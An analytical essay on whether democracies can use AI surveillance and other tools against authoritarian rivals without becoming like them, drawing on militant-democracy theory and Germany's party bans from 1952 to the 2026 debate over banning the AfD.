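# Can democracies use AI surveillance and control against authoritarian rivals without becoming like them?

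## The theory of militant democracy and the problem AI poses for it

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who seek to abolish it. German lawyers call it *wehrhafte* or *streitbare Demokratie*, a democracy that is able or ready to fight. Its usual instruments are party bans and limits on speech. The legal scholar Ulrich Wagrandl describes them as restrictions of some rights, for some people, that protect the system of rights as a whole. The doctrine dates from the 1930s and many constitutions absorbed it after 1945. Worry about the health of democracy has now revived interest in it, as Patrick Nitzschner observes in *Democratising militant democracy?*

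People who build AI have begun to argue, along similar lines, that authoritarian states will use AI to control their own populations and overpower others, so democracies need powerful AI to defend themselves. Some of these AI tools could monitor an entire population. The older doctrine's claims are the starting point for judging whether it can justify such tools and whether a state that adopted them would keep the limits that make it liberal.

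### Weimar and Loewenstein's diagnosis

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first parliamentary democracy, lasted from 1919 to 1933. After failing to seize power by force in Munich in 1923, Adolf Hitler pursued it through elections. President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933. Within two months, an emergency decree had suspended civil liberties and the Reichstag had voted to let the government make laws without it. The Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels later said that one of democracy's best jokes was that it gave its enemies the means to destroy it.

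Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer of Jewish descent, left for the United States after the Nazis took power and taught at Amherst College. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) argued that fascism was a technique for gaining and holding power, not an ideology, and that it worked only because democracies were open to it. In his account, a fascist movement registers as a party and claims every right that a party has. It wins seats, which proportional representation makes easier, and its deputies use parliamentary immunity to attack parliament. Its meeting stewards grow into a uniformed militia, which frightens opponents and binds members together more tightly than an ordinary party could. Its propaganda appeals to emotion, while its obstruction stops institutions from working. It stages a coup last, once its opponents are too weak to resist.

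Loewenstein described Weimar's defences with some contempt. Parliament passed a law for the protection of the Republic after nationalists murdered the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, but Bavaria openly defied it and hostile courts weakened it. A national ban on political uniforms came only in the spring of 1932 and lasted less than two months. Loewenstein argued that the Republic collapsed because it took legality to mean that it had to let even parties that rejected democratic rules compete for power.

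Loewenstein's argument depends mostly on his claim that fascism is a technique. He knew the obvious objection that governments cannot suppress ideas by statute. Germany's ban on socialist organisations from 1878 to 1890, for example, had not stopped the Social Democrats from returning. He accepted the objection for socialism but not for fascism, because he thought a technique, unlike an idea, can be beaten once its opponents recognise it. This answer is much weaker if fascism also had convictions behind it, as its followers' devotion suggests. He then drew an analogy with war. Democracies had suspended constitutional principles between 1914 and 1918, and few people had seriously objected. He argued that democracies were now under siege from within and had to save themselves "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles".

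Loewenstein's second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), sorted the laws that European states had passed against extremists into fourteen groups. Several dealt with force, covering treason, private armies, military training and firearms. Others restricted ordinary politics, including bans on subversive parties, the loss of parliamentary seats, limits on assembly and the press, and loyalty requirements for public officials. The last two groups matter most here. The thirteenth was a trained political police to discover, supervise and repress anti-democratic activity, and Loewenstein noted without embarrassment that the democracies setting one up were following the example of the dictatorships. The fourteenth was defence against subversion from abroad, such as propaganda, foreign agents and secret money. Surveillance and defence against foreign subversion were therefore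 part of the doctrine from the beginning, though neither was central to it.

Loewenstein's evidence is more mixed than he allowed. Finland supports his argument best. It passed laws against the Communists in 1930, used the same powers against the far-right Lapua movement when it rebelled, and remained a parliamentary democracy. Czechoslovakia had the most complete legislation, including police surveillance of a dissolved party's members and sympathisers. Yet its banned National Socialists reappeared as the Sudeten German party, which won forty-four seats in 1935 and helped Hitler break up the country three years later. In Austria, Chancellor Dollfuss outlawed subversive movements of every kind in 1933 and the following February crushed the Socialists, who were loyal to the constitution. Estonia, which Loewenstein praised for preserving democracy "by undemocratic methods", is the most difficult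 case for his argument. He expected President Päts's emergency rule to be transitional, but Päts kept the state of emergency in force until the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940.

Loewenstein was willing to call the result "authoritarian" democracy. He defined it, at least for a transitional period, as disciplined authority applied "by liberal-minded men" for liberal ends, and he wanted those men to remain responsible to the people through constitutional processes. But he said little about what happens when the men in charge are not liberal-minded, as had already happened in Austria by 1937.

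e-flux Conversations' *Trump and the History of "Militant Democracy" in the US* summarises the historian Udi Greenberg's argument, which links the doctrine to the preventive detention of Japanese Americans and of thousands of Latin American citizens during the Second World War. This wartime use in the United States raises a different worry, because descent was enough to put a Japanese American family in a camp, whereas Loewenstein's laws at least required membership of a movement.

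### Kelsen's refusal and the modern dispute

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist and main drafter of his country's 1920 constitution, saw the same danger but drew the opposite conclusion. In 1932, with the Weimar Republic close to its end, he wrote that a democracy which asserts itself against the will of the majority "has stopped being a democracy". He argued that supporting democracy meant staying "faithful to one's flag, even when the ship is sinking". Although the Nazis persecuted him, he still held this view after 1945.

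Baume and Ragazzoni (2026), in *The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy*, trace this firmness to the foundations of Kelsen's theory. Kelsen was a relativist about political values. He held that nobody can prove a political goal absolutely right, so the state must give each citizen's opinion equal regard. Majority rule follows from this because it makes the law agree with as many citizens' wills as possible. Compromise and continuing debate protect minorities, who keep the chance of becoming the majority. On this view, a state that excludes some opinions in advance claims a knowledge of the good that no one has. *Democratic equality and militant democracy* takes up the related objection that militancy violates the political equality it sets out to protect.

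Kelsen and Loewenstein disagree less than they first appear to. Kelsen tolerated the peaceful expression of opinions but not force, so he could have accepted Loewenstein's laws against private armies and illegal weapons. They disagree about parties, speech and seats in parliament. Kelsen admitted that the line between spreading an idea and preparing a coup is hard to draw, and gave no method for drawing it. Baume and Ragazzoni add that he was too hopeful about compromise, since some minorities have no prospect of ever governing and majorities have little reason to accommodate them. Kelsen's theory also has an internal tension. If the majority's right to rule depends on the minority's chance to replace it, then a majority that abolishes elections loses that right, and it is not obvious why democrats must stand by. The legal scholar Quoc Loc Hong (2017) builds on Kelsen's theory of democracy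 to argue that a state can suppress antidemocratic expression and still preserve freedom of speech.

Few theorists today defend Kelsen outright. Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman come closest, though their main objection to militant democracy is one Kelsen never quite made. They argue that someone has to decide who the enemies of democracy are, and that this decision determines who belongs to the political community. It therefore comes before any democratic vote, and no earlier rule can settle it, so it contains "an irreducible element of arbitrariness". Those who hold this power can then use it against ordinary rivals, damaging democracy as the antidemocrats would have.

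Baume and Ragazzoni answer that voters can draw such lines, and point to the Swiss referendum of February 2020 that extended an anti-racism law to cover discrimination based on sexual orientation. The example only partly supports their answer, because Swiss voters approved a general rule about conduct, while the critics worry about declaring a particular party with seats and supporters an enemy.

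Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, defends militant democracy but takes the Kelsenian objection seriously. He grants that governments may fight their enemies "until they become like their enemies", and calls this something closer to a genuine paradox. He gives less weight to the charge that the doctrine is elitist because it sets judges over voters. In *Citizens as Militant Democrats* (2022), he argues that democracies do not have to choose between the courts and the people. Müller has also pointed out, in an argument David Schupmann discusses, that the countries that most need militant democracy cannot have it, because by then their democrats are too weak to use it. Schupmann would build the defence into the constitution beforehand, through provisions that no majority can amend, restrictions on political rights and a constitutional court with the final say.

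Alexander Kirshner concedes more to the critics. Liberal Currents' *Antidemocratic Candidates and Democracy* contrasts him with Loewenstein, who would meet intolerance with intolerance. Kirshner holds that antidemocrats are still citizens with a claim to take part in politics. The state may restrict them when they threaten other people's ability to participate, but only as far as protecting that ability requires. He considers even a justified restriction a democratic loss, and says the state that imposed it has a duty to restore full participation. This seems to me the most defensible form of the doctrine, because it gives the state a reason to lift its restrictions.

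### From party bans to AI surveillance

These arguments all concern measures like party bans, which have features that soften the objections to them. The state must name the organisation, so even if the choice of enemy is arbitrary, it is made in public. In Germany, which has banned two parties since 1952, only the Federal Constitutional Court can ban a party, after a hearing in which the party defends itself. The court publishes its reasons, and voters can judge the government that brought the case. Czechoslovakia's sweeping law of 1933 likewise gave the final decision to its Supreme Administrative Tribunal.

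Surveillance is useful largely because its targets do not know about it, which also means they cannot contest it. Bulk interception collects communications in quantity and then selects which to examine, so it takes in people whom nobody suspects of anything. Automated data analysis uses software to join separate databases and search them for links, patterns or profiles, and it has to search everyone's records to pick out a few. Who counts as an enemy then depends on search terms, risk scores and training data, and officials might never state that decision in a form a court could review.

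This undoes the safeguards in the theories as well as those in the law. Kirshner's test is whether a particular group threatens the participation of others, so it cannot be applied to a search that begins before there is any suspect. Kelsen's boundary between opinion and action offers even less protection. AI may be able to infer what people think from what they buy, read or say about other matters, which would give the state access to opinions they have never expressed.

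Loewenstein was also concerned with a different enemy. The fascists he wrote about were citizens who claimed democratic rights in order to end them, and his doctrine took away the rights they were abusing. A rival foreign state claims no such rights, so a democracy cannot take away its seat in parliament or its licence to march. Domestic measures against it therefore fall on citizens and residents whose messages might reveal its agents, propaganda or money. The justification shifts from "these people are abusing their freedom" to "the country is in danger", which sets no limit on whose freedom may be restricted.

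### Amodei's rule and its critics

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made the fullest recent case for adopting AI as a democratic defence. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he argued that autocrats have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how inhumane people will be. He warned that AI could remove that check and let the country that leads in AI dominate the rest. He proposed denying advanced chips to China and arming democracies with AI, on the principle that they should use it for national defence in "all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

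He discusses four tools:

- Fully autonomous weapons, such as swarms of armed drones that could defeat an army or follow every citizen.
- AI surveillance, which could read and make sense of the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including those who have never said so.
- AI propaganda, in which a personal AI agent comes to know someone over years and shapes that person's opinions.
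- Strategic decision-making, a "virtual Bismarck" that advises a state on diplomacy, war and the economy.

He draws the firmest lines around the second and third, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which he considers illegitimate outright. He doubts that existing American law is enough to prevent them, because the government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to map citizens' loyalties. He would support new legislation, perhaps a constitutional amendment. Autonomous weapons and strategic advice also have legitimate defensive uses, so for these he asks for caution and oversight, possibly by branches of government other than the executive. His main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", with a handful of people able to command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

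Amodei is closer to Loewenstein than to Kelsen, but he worries more than Loewenstein did about democracy's defenders. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies such as his own. In a passage quoted by Futurism, he says the tools needed to fight autocracies can, "if taken too far, be turned inward to create tyranny."

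The rule still leaves much unresolved. The red line covers surveillance that is both domestic and massive, while Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. Foreign and domestic communications are hard to separate, and a programme with a narrow target can widen. Because the rule is comparative, a government can pass by pointing to a worse one, which gets easier as the adversary becomes more repressive. Another problem is who applies the rule, which became concrete when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the limits in the company's contract.

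Critics have attacked the premise more than where the line is drawn. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* objects that "autocratic" describes how a state treats its own people, whereas what matters to other countries is whether it is aggressive. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of Chinese AI repression. The article argues that the United States has a far worse record of attacking other countries. It also accuses him of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive preparations look like aggression to another, which then arms itself. An alliance of democracies racing for AI supremacy could provoke the Chinese hostility it was meant to deter.

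The distinction is sound, and Amodei's essay does not adequately address it. He partly answers it by arguing that a decisive lead in AI would be dangerous whatever its owner intends today, and he mentions cyberattacks on Taiwan. But an argument from capability applies to every leading state, including the United States. Loewenstein was more careful when he wrote about foreign subversion, because he cited acts such as the Gestapo's 1935 kidnapping of the journalist Berthold Jacob from Switzerland. Such acts can justify a specific defence in a way that a regime's character cannot. But the objection does not weaken Amodei's case for restraint at home, which would hold even if China threatened nobody.

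Current Affairs and Quartz also point to his commercial interests. Anthropic sells AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and Quartz reads the essay partly as a positioning statement by a company in the race it describes. These interests are a reason to check his forecasts against other evidence, but they have less bearing on the prohibitions he proposes, some of which would cost his company business.

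### What becoming like the adversary would mean

Democracies and dictatorships already use much of the same technology, so using the same tools cannot be the test of whether a democracy has become like its authoritarian rivals. Democracies need to avoid AI-enabled authoritarianism, which is rule that uses AI to watch, sort, persuade or coerce a population so that opposition cannot organise.

In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most Uyghurs live, police have used a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' home visits and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the system's mobile app and reported in 2019 that lawful behaviour, such as avoiding the front door or using an unusual amount of electricity, could attract suspicion. The authorities sent some of the people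 the system flagged to detention camps without charge or access to an independent court.

The more plausible danger is that a democracy ends up with such a system through steps that each seemed reasonable to the people who took them, since it is unlikely to adopt one by open decision. Hong quotes Susanne Baer, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, as saying that "a state engaged in self-defence tends to go too far". This can happen in at least three ways.

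Function creep is the use of a power or a dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. Dollfuss's move from outlawing extremists to crushing the Socialists is an early political example. AI makes function creep easier. A database built to find foreign agents already holds the records of journalists and opposition politicians, and searching for them takes minutes, whereas recruiting and training a political police force would have taken years.

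The ratchet effect is the claim that governments do not fully give back the powers they take in an emergency. Estonia fits the claim but Finland does not, so it describes a tendency that needs testing against evidence, not a fixed rule. Surveillance systems may be especially prone to the effect because the money is already spent, agencies have come to rely on the results, and the work is secret, so few outsiders can say that the emergency has passed. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.

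The third route needs no misconduct by the people who built the system, because a later government that is hostile to democracy can inherit its powers. Article 48 of the Weimar constitution gave the president emergency powers, which democratic governments relied on in the Republic's early crises. The decree that suspended civil liberties in February 1933 rested on the same article. Hitler's government still needed policemen, clerks and informers who would cooperate. A government that inherited a working system of automated surveillance would need far fewer of them, so Amodei's point about the number of people involved matters as much here as it does for drones.

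### Six questions

The dispute between Loewenstein and his critics, together with these routes of erosion, raises six questions about any power a democracy takes to defend itself, from a party ban to a police database.

1. Who is the target? A named organisation can answer back. A whole population, or a category such as "extremists", cannot, and a vague category leaves room for function creep.
2. What must be proved? The standard may be violence, a plan to abolish democracy, membership, a foreign link or a statistical resemblance to other suspects. The lower it is, the more opponents it can reach.
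3. Who decides? Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's objection bites hardest when the government picks its own enemies, or when software picks them and no official can explain the choice.
4. How long does the power last? A fixed end forces someone to argue for renewal. Without one, the burden falls on those who want the power back.
5. Who can review it? Review requires a body that is independent of the government, has access to the facts and can order the practice to stop. For secret measures it also requires a way to begin when the people affected do not know that they are affected.
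6. Who inherits it? The safeguards have to be judged as they would work under a government that wanted to get round them.

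## German party bans from 1952 to the AfD

The drafters of West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, had lived through the fall of the Weimar Republic, and in Article 21 they adopted Loewenstein's best-known remedy, the party ban. The article makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic. The free democratic basic order is the core of the constitution, made up of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Only the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe can find a party unconstitutional, and it has banned two, in 1952 and 1956.

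### How a ban works

The Bundestag (the federal parliament), the Bundesrat (the chamber of state governments) and the federal government may each apply for a ban. A state government may also apply, but only against a party confined to that state. The court first hears the party's reply and decides whether the case should go ahead. After a full hearing, a ruling against the party needs two-thirds of the panel, or six of its eight judges. If the application succeeds, the court dissolves the party and forbids anyone to set up a substitute. It can also confiscate the party's assets, and the party's members of the Bundestag lose their seats.

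Ordinary associations have much less protection. *12 Thesen zum NPD Urteil*, a set of theses on the court's 2017 ruling, points out that the federal interior minister can ban an association active nationwide, and a state interior minister can ban one active in a single state. Interior ministers can't ban parties, because they belong to parties themselves and would be outlawing their competitors. Weimar's interior ministers did have that power, and Prussia's used it against the Nazis in 1922, while Bavaria let them continue.

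Under what lawyers call the party privilege, no authority may treat a party as illegal until the court has ruled, however hostile to the constitution its programme is. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman object that deciding who counts as an enemy of democracy is always partly arbitrary. The privilege does not remove that arbitrariness, but it leaves the decision to judges, who gain nothing from it at the next election.

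A simple majority in parliament could weaken this protection. Article 21 gives the court the power to ban parties, but the rule that its judges must be elected by a two-thirds majority is only in an ordinary statute. In December 2024 the Bundestag and Bundesrat wrote the court's structure and its judges' twelve-year terms into the Basic Law, because they feared that a future government might try to capture the court, as governments in Poland and Hungary had done with theirs. They left out the two-thirds rule. A hostile government with an ordinary majority could therefore still try to fill the court with its supporters and then ask it to ban the opposition.

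### The first two bans

The Socialist Reich Party (SRP) was the easier case. Former Nazis founded it in 1949, and its best-known speaker, Otto Ernst Remer, had helped put down the July 1944 plot against Hitler. The party won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony in May 1951, and the federal government applied for a ban that November. The court issued an interim order in July 1952 barring the party from campaigning, and dissolved it in October.

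The judges found that the SRP resembled the Nazi party in its ideas, its leaders and its internal structure, in which members had to obey those above them. They also defined the free democratic basic order for the first time, including in it human rights, the separation of powers, independent courts and the right to form an opposition. The SRP's deputies lost their seats. Few people have objected to the ban, either at the time or since.

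The Communist Party of Germany (KPD) was a harder case, and more relevant to how democracies should deal with authoritarian rivals. East Germany's ruling party financed the KPD and steered its policy, so the West German government saw it as the domestic arm of a hostile state. In its 1952 programme, the KPD called for the revolutionary overthrow of Chancellor Adenauer's government. But its share of the federal vote fell from 5.7 per cent in 1949 to 2.2 per cent in 1953, when it lost all its seats in the Bundestag.

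The government had applied in November 1951, a few days after applying to ban the SRP, but the court took almost five years to decide. Drawing on government files, the historian Josef Foschepoth has argued that ministers improperly pressured the judges through confidential contacts. Parliament also passed a law that would have moved the case to the court's other panel if the judges had not decided it by the end of August 1956. They issued the ban on 17 August.

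The court held that a party was unconstitutional only if it took an actively combative, aggressive stance towards the existing order, and not merely because it rejected the constitution's values. But a party could meet this standard even if it had no realistic prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future. Had the court required such a prospect, the government would have had to explain how a party with 2.2 per cent of the vote threatened a state that was growing richer and more stable every year.

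### What followed the Communist ban

Police closed the party's offices and seized its newspapers on the day of the judgment. Prosecutors could charge anyone who kept the organisation going, and they could also bring charges under political offences that parliament had added to the criminal code in 1951. Those offences also applied to people outside the party who belonged to peace groups, youth organisations and cultural societies that prosecutors regarded as Communist fronts.

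The usual figures come from the legal scholar Alexander von Brünneck's *Politische Justiz gegen Kommunisten in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1978), which estimated that the authorities investigated about 125,000 people between 1951 and 1968 and that the courts convicted 6,000 to 7,000. Other estimates run as high as 200,000 investigations and 10,000 convictions. Part of the gap probably comes from what each historian counts, since one person could face several proceedings. None of these figures measures the effect of the 1956 ban alone, because they all start five years before it.

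In both sets of figures, however, about one investigation in twenty ended in a conviction. Suspects who were never convicted could still spend months in custody or lose their jobs when the police visited their employers. Some of the convicted had been in Nazi prisons and concentration camps, and the law on compensation for Nazi persecution allowed the authorities to withdraw their pensions for opposing the new constitutional order.

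West German officials also looked for Communist influence among people whom nobody suspected of anything. Foschepoth's *Überwachtes Deutschland* (2012) describes how they opened, seized and destroyed enormous quantities of East German mail during the 1950s and 1960s, looking for propaganda. Intelligence services would now call this bulk collection. The ban did not cause the practice, which began earlier and rested partly on other laws. But both had the same justification, the threat from a rival state, and officials applied it not only to a party that had a lawyer but to everyone who received letters from the East.

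The state eventually retreated. In 1961 the Constitutional Court held that the state could not punish people for work they had done for a party before the court banned it. In 1968 parliament narrowed the political offences and granted an amnesty. That same year, after talks with the justice ministry, Communists founded a new party under a slightly different name, the DKP, and the authorities let it operate. West Germany remained a democracy throughout, which counts against the most pessimistic version of the ratchet effect. But the correction took twelve years, and nobody has lifted the original ban. A ruling under Article 21 has no end date, so the government got round it by pretending that the DKP was a new party.

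### Informants in the party leadership

The next application came nearly four decades later, in 1993, when the federal government asked the court to ban a small neo-Nazi group called the FAP. The court found that it had too little organisation and support to count as a party, and the interior minister then banned it as an ordinary association.

The National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), founded in 1964, was clearly a party. After a wave of far-right violence in 2000, the federal government, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat all asked the Federal Constitutional Court to ban it. The court scheduled hearings for February 2002. Shortly before they were due to begin, an interior ministry official told one of the judges that a party member summoned to testify would need an intelligence service's permission.

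Wolfgang Frenz, a senior NPD official in North Rhine-Westphalia, had informed for that state's domestic intelligence service for more than thirty years. The applications to ban the party quoted his antisemitic writing as evidence of what it stood for. The court cancelled the hearings, and further inquiries showed that, of about 200 members of the NPD's national and state executives, roughly thirty were working for the federal or state intelligence services.

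On 18 March 2003, four of the seven judges hearing the case voted to continue. They argued that the state had a duty to avert danger and that the court could sift the evidence as the case proceeded. The other three considered the defect fatal. They reasoned that a party cannot answer freely for its aims if the state helps shape them, or defend itself fairly if its opponent has people present when it plans its defence. Continuing required six votes, so the case ended without any finding about the NPD. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, also attributes the failure mainly to the informants in the party's upper ranks.

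The intelligence services had placed informants in the NPD to learn how dangerous it was, but their presence made it impossible to prove the danger in the one court that could act on it. No one had planned this, and the agencies of the sixteen states and the federal government had not even told one another whom they were paying. An intelligence service wants to keep its sources secret and in place, while a court has to know where a statement came from before it can hold a party responsible for it.

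The informants did the damage by taking part in the party's work. When an informant on a party executive votes, writes and recruits, nobody can later separate the state's contribution from the party's own. Software that analyses published speeches doesn't create this problem, but intelligence services also take part online. In 2022 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that German domestic intelligence officers were running hundreds of fake far-right accounts and posting extremist material to keep them credible. Language models could run far more such accounts. A court judging a movement organised mostly in chat groups would then have to separate the state's contribution from the movement's own, as in 2003, but without a list of thirty names to start from.

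### The 2017 judgment

The second attempt to ban the NPD began after police discovered in 2011 that a neo-Nazi cell, the National Socialist Underground, had murdered ten people over several years. The Bundesrat applied alone in December 2013. This time the court would not open the hearing until the Bundesrat proved that the services had withdrawn their informants from the party's leadership.

In the headnotes to the court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017*, the judges set out rules based on the lesson of 2003. They called a party ban the "sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" that a democracy has against an organised enemy, and said its use requires freedom from state interference and a fair trial. The services must withdraw their informants from a party's leadership by the time an applicant publicly announces that it will seek a ban. The case may not rest in any important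 way on material that informants helped to produce. The services also may not spy on the party to learn how it plans to defend itself, whether through informants or intercepted messages.

According to the court's press release, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional system with an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community". The court found that this aim violated human dignity and was incompatible with democracy, and that the party was working towards it systematically. That would have been enough for a ban under the 1956 standard, but the court unanimously rejected the application.

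The Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the NPD in 2017 because it had added a requirement to the test for banning a party. Article 21 covers parties that "seek" to abolish the free democratic basic order, and the judges held that a party does so only if there are specific and weighty indications that it could at least possibly succeed. Molier and Rijpkema (2018), in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, call this the "potentiality" criterion (*Potentialität*). In adopting it, the court expressly abandoned its 1956 view that a party's prospects do not matter.

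The new threshold is still fairly low. An applicant does not have to show violence, a concrete danger or even a probability of success. The judges consider together the party's members, money, organisation, election results, allies, reach in society, the offices it holds and the methods it uses. The NPD had fewer than 6,000 members, had won 1.3 per cent in the 2013 federal election and no longer sat in any state parliament. The court considered local intimidation by its supporters a matter for the police and the criminal law.

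The change rested on the court's view that Article 21 allows the state to act against an organisation that may be able to put its convictions into effect, but does not prohibit convictions or world views themselves. That principle would rule out much of what AI surveillance makes possible, since inferring from people's messages that they oppose democracy does not show whether they could do anything to end it. The new test also brought German law closer to that of the European Court of Human Rights, although Schuldt, in *Mixed Signals of Europeanization*, argues that it still falls short of the European threshold.

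Whether the KPD would have survived the 2017 test is uncertain. Its election results were weak enough for it to survive easily, but the test also considers a party's allies, and the KPD's chief ally was a neighbouring state with Soviet troops on its soil. The court has never had to decide how far a foreign patron's strength can make up for a party's weakness at home. If it gave the patron much weight, a government could again ban a party with 2 per cent of the vote by pointing to a foreign rival's power.

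The judgment is good evidence that a court can tighten its own standard without pressure from parliament, even when the defendant is unpopular. But the court could do this only after the Bundesrat brought a public case against a named party, which had lawyers and every reason to contest the old rule. The old standard lasted just over sixty years, largely because no application in between got far enough for the court to revisit it. People under secret surveillance seldom know enough to challenge the rules in court. The ruling also did not restrict surveillance of the NPD, and the domestic intelligence service went on monitoring the party although the court considered it too weak to ban.

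Parliament soon introduced a lesser penalty for parties that cannot be banned under the new test. The judges had remarked that such penalties were up to the legislators who can amend the constitution, and within six months the Bundestag and Bundesrat amended Article 21 to exclude anti-constitutional parties from state funding and tax relief. The court again decides by a two-thirds majority, but applicants do not have to show that the party could achieve its aims. On 23 January 2024, the court excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), for six years.

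This restriction fits Kirshner's theory much better than a ban does. The party can still campaign and win seats, and anyone who wants to extend the exclusion has to argue for it in court again. The drawback of the lower threshold is that it lets the state disadvantage a party for its aims alone, a position the court had just abandoned for bans.

### The AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD) is far larger than any of these parties. It began in 2013 as a party of economists opposed to the euro, moved steadily to the right, and won 20.8 per cent in the federal election of February 2025, the second-highest share. Calls for a ban grew louder after the investigative newsroom Correctiv reported on a November 2023 meeting in Potsdam where AfD politicians, wealthy businesspeople and right-wing extremists discussed pressing people to leave Germany, including German citizens from immigrant families.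 Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running chronicle of the dispute, counts 3.6 million people at more than 1,300 protests in the weeks after the report.

The Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), Germany's domestic intelligence service, had been monitoring the AfD as a "suspected case" of extremism, a classification the courts had upheld. In May 2025 the BfV reclassified the whole party as "confirmed right-wing extremist", saying that an extremist outlook that disregards human dignity shaped the party as a whole. Its report of about 1,100 pages relied heavily on public statements by AfD politicians, so the evidence did not have the weakness that ended the 2003 case.

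The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne largely granted its urgent application against the new classification. That ruling is provisional, and the court plans to open the hearing in the main case on 10 March 2027. The case is formally separate from any ban, as Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Rückt ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren näher?* (2026) explains. The BfV, supervised by the interior ministry, decides whom to watch, while the Constitutional Court decides whom to ban, and neither has to follow the other. But the case matters a great deal politically, because many Christian Democrats do not want to discuss a ban until it is over.

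Supporters of a ban built their case in the summer of 2026. Abendzeitung's *Gutachten* (2026) reports that in June a group of experts rated the prospects of an application as good after examining the AfD's programme, manifestos, parliamentary motions and statements by its officials. In August at least 1,051 lawyers signed an open letter calling on politicians to start proceedings without delay, according to ntv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026).

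Later that month the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, a Social Democrat, and Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed narrower proceedings against the party's *völkisch*, or ethnic-nationalist, part, and above all against its branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. ntv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) adds that they do not expect the court to ban the whole party. The law allows the court to ban a self-contained part of a party. A partial ban would leave people in the rest of the country free to vote for the AfD, but it would hit the party where its support is strongest, and members could move to a branch that the court had left alone.

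The election in Saxony-Anhalt in September changed the tone of the debate. The AfD won 43.8 per cent (Radio Hamburg, *Senator Grote unterstützt Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren*) and came within reach of governing a state for the first time. Two days after the vote, Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a federal-state working group on how to deal with the party. He wanted it to consider every legal option with an open mind, and described a ban as the last resort. Soon afterwards, Hamburg's parliament voted for a quick examination of a ban, with the support of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left, according to RTL's *Hamburgische Bürgerschaft für schnelle Prüfung eines AfD-Verbots* (2026).

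Before Germany's interior ministers met in Hamburg at the beginning of December, Social Democratic ministers from three states pressed for an examination of a possible AfD ban, as Stuttgarter Zeitung's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbot* reported. The proposal did not make the official agenda because it lacked Christian Democratic support, according to Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026). The conference ended on 4 December without a decision on the AfD.

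The state governments then took the matter to the Bundesrat. On 8 December, the day Saxony-Anhalt's parliament elected Ulrich Siegmund as the first AfD head of a state government, ten states announced that they wanted to examine a ban, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026). By 9 December a majority looked likely for a vote on 18 December to set up a working group that would collect evidence. The Bundesrat would apply to the court only if the group concluded that an application could succeed. It is unclear whether the federal interior ministry will take part.

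#### The case for a ban and the case against it

Supporters of a ban argue first that Article 21 of the constitution exists for a party that rejects human dignity and is strong enough to act on that view, and they believe they can prove both points about the AfD. The AfD satisfies the 2017 test of potential if any party does. Andy Grote, Hamburg's interior minister, who chaired the December conference, told reporters that the AfD was forcing the state into an examination. Knauth (2026), in *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*, quotes him as saying that the party has an "impressive" history of radicalisation and will probably radicalise further.

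Most opponents of a ban do not defend the AfD. Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister, says democrats should want to beat the party by governing well instead of banning it. Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, points to the NPD and warns that a case could take years and still fail. Markus Söder, who leads Bavaria's Christian Social Union, fears it would turn the AfD into a martyr. Frauke Rostalski, a legal scholar who sits on the German Ethics Council, argues that shutting a party out of political competition could damage citizens' trust in the state and would not remove the concerns about migration, the economy and security that bring the AfD its votes. Chancellor Friedrich Merz is sceptical about banning the whole party but has not ruled out action against its *völkisch* part. In an INSA poll of 1,000 people in May 2026, 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

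Rostalski's objection is the most fundamental, because it would hold even if the application were certain to succeed. The court could dissolve the AfD but not make its millions of voters support another party, and they would have reason to think their opponents had cheated them. Her point that a ban would not address voters' concerns is weaker, since no one proposes a ban as a substitute for policy. It is hard to test whether a ban would make the AfD a martyr. The SRP's voters caused little trouble after the 1952 ban, but that party was much smaller, and the economy was booming.

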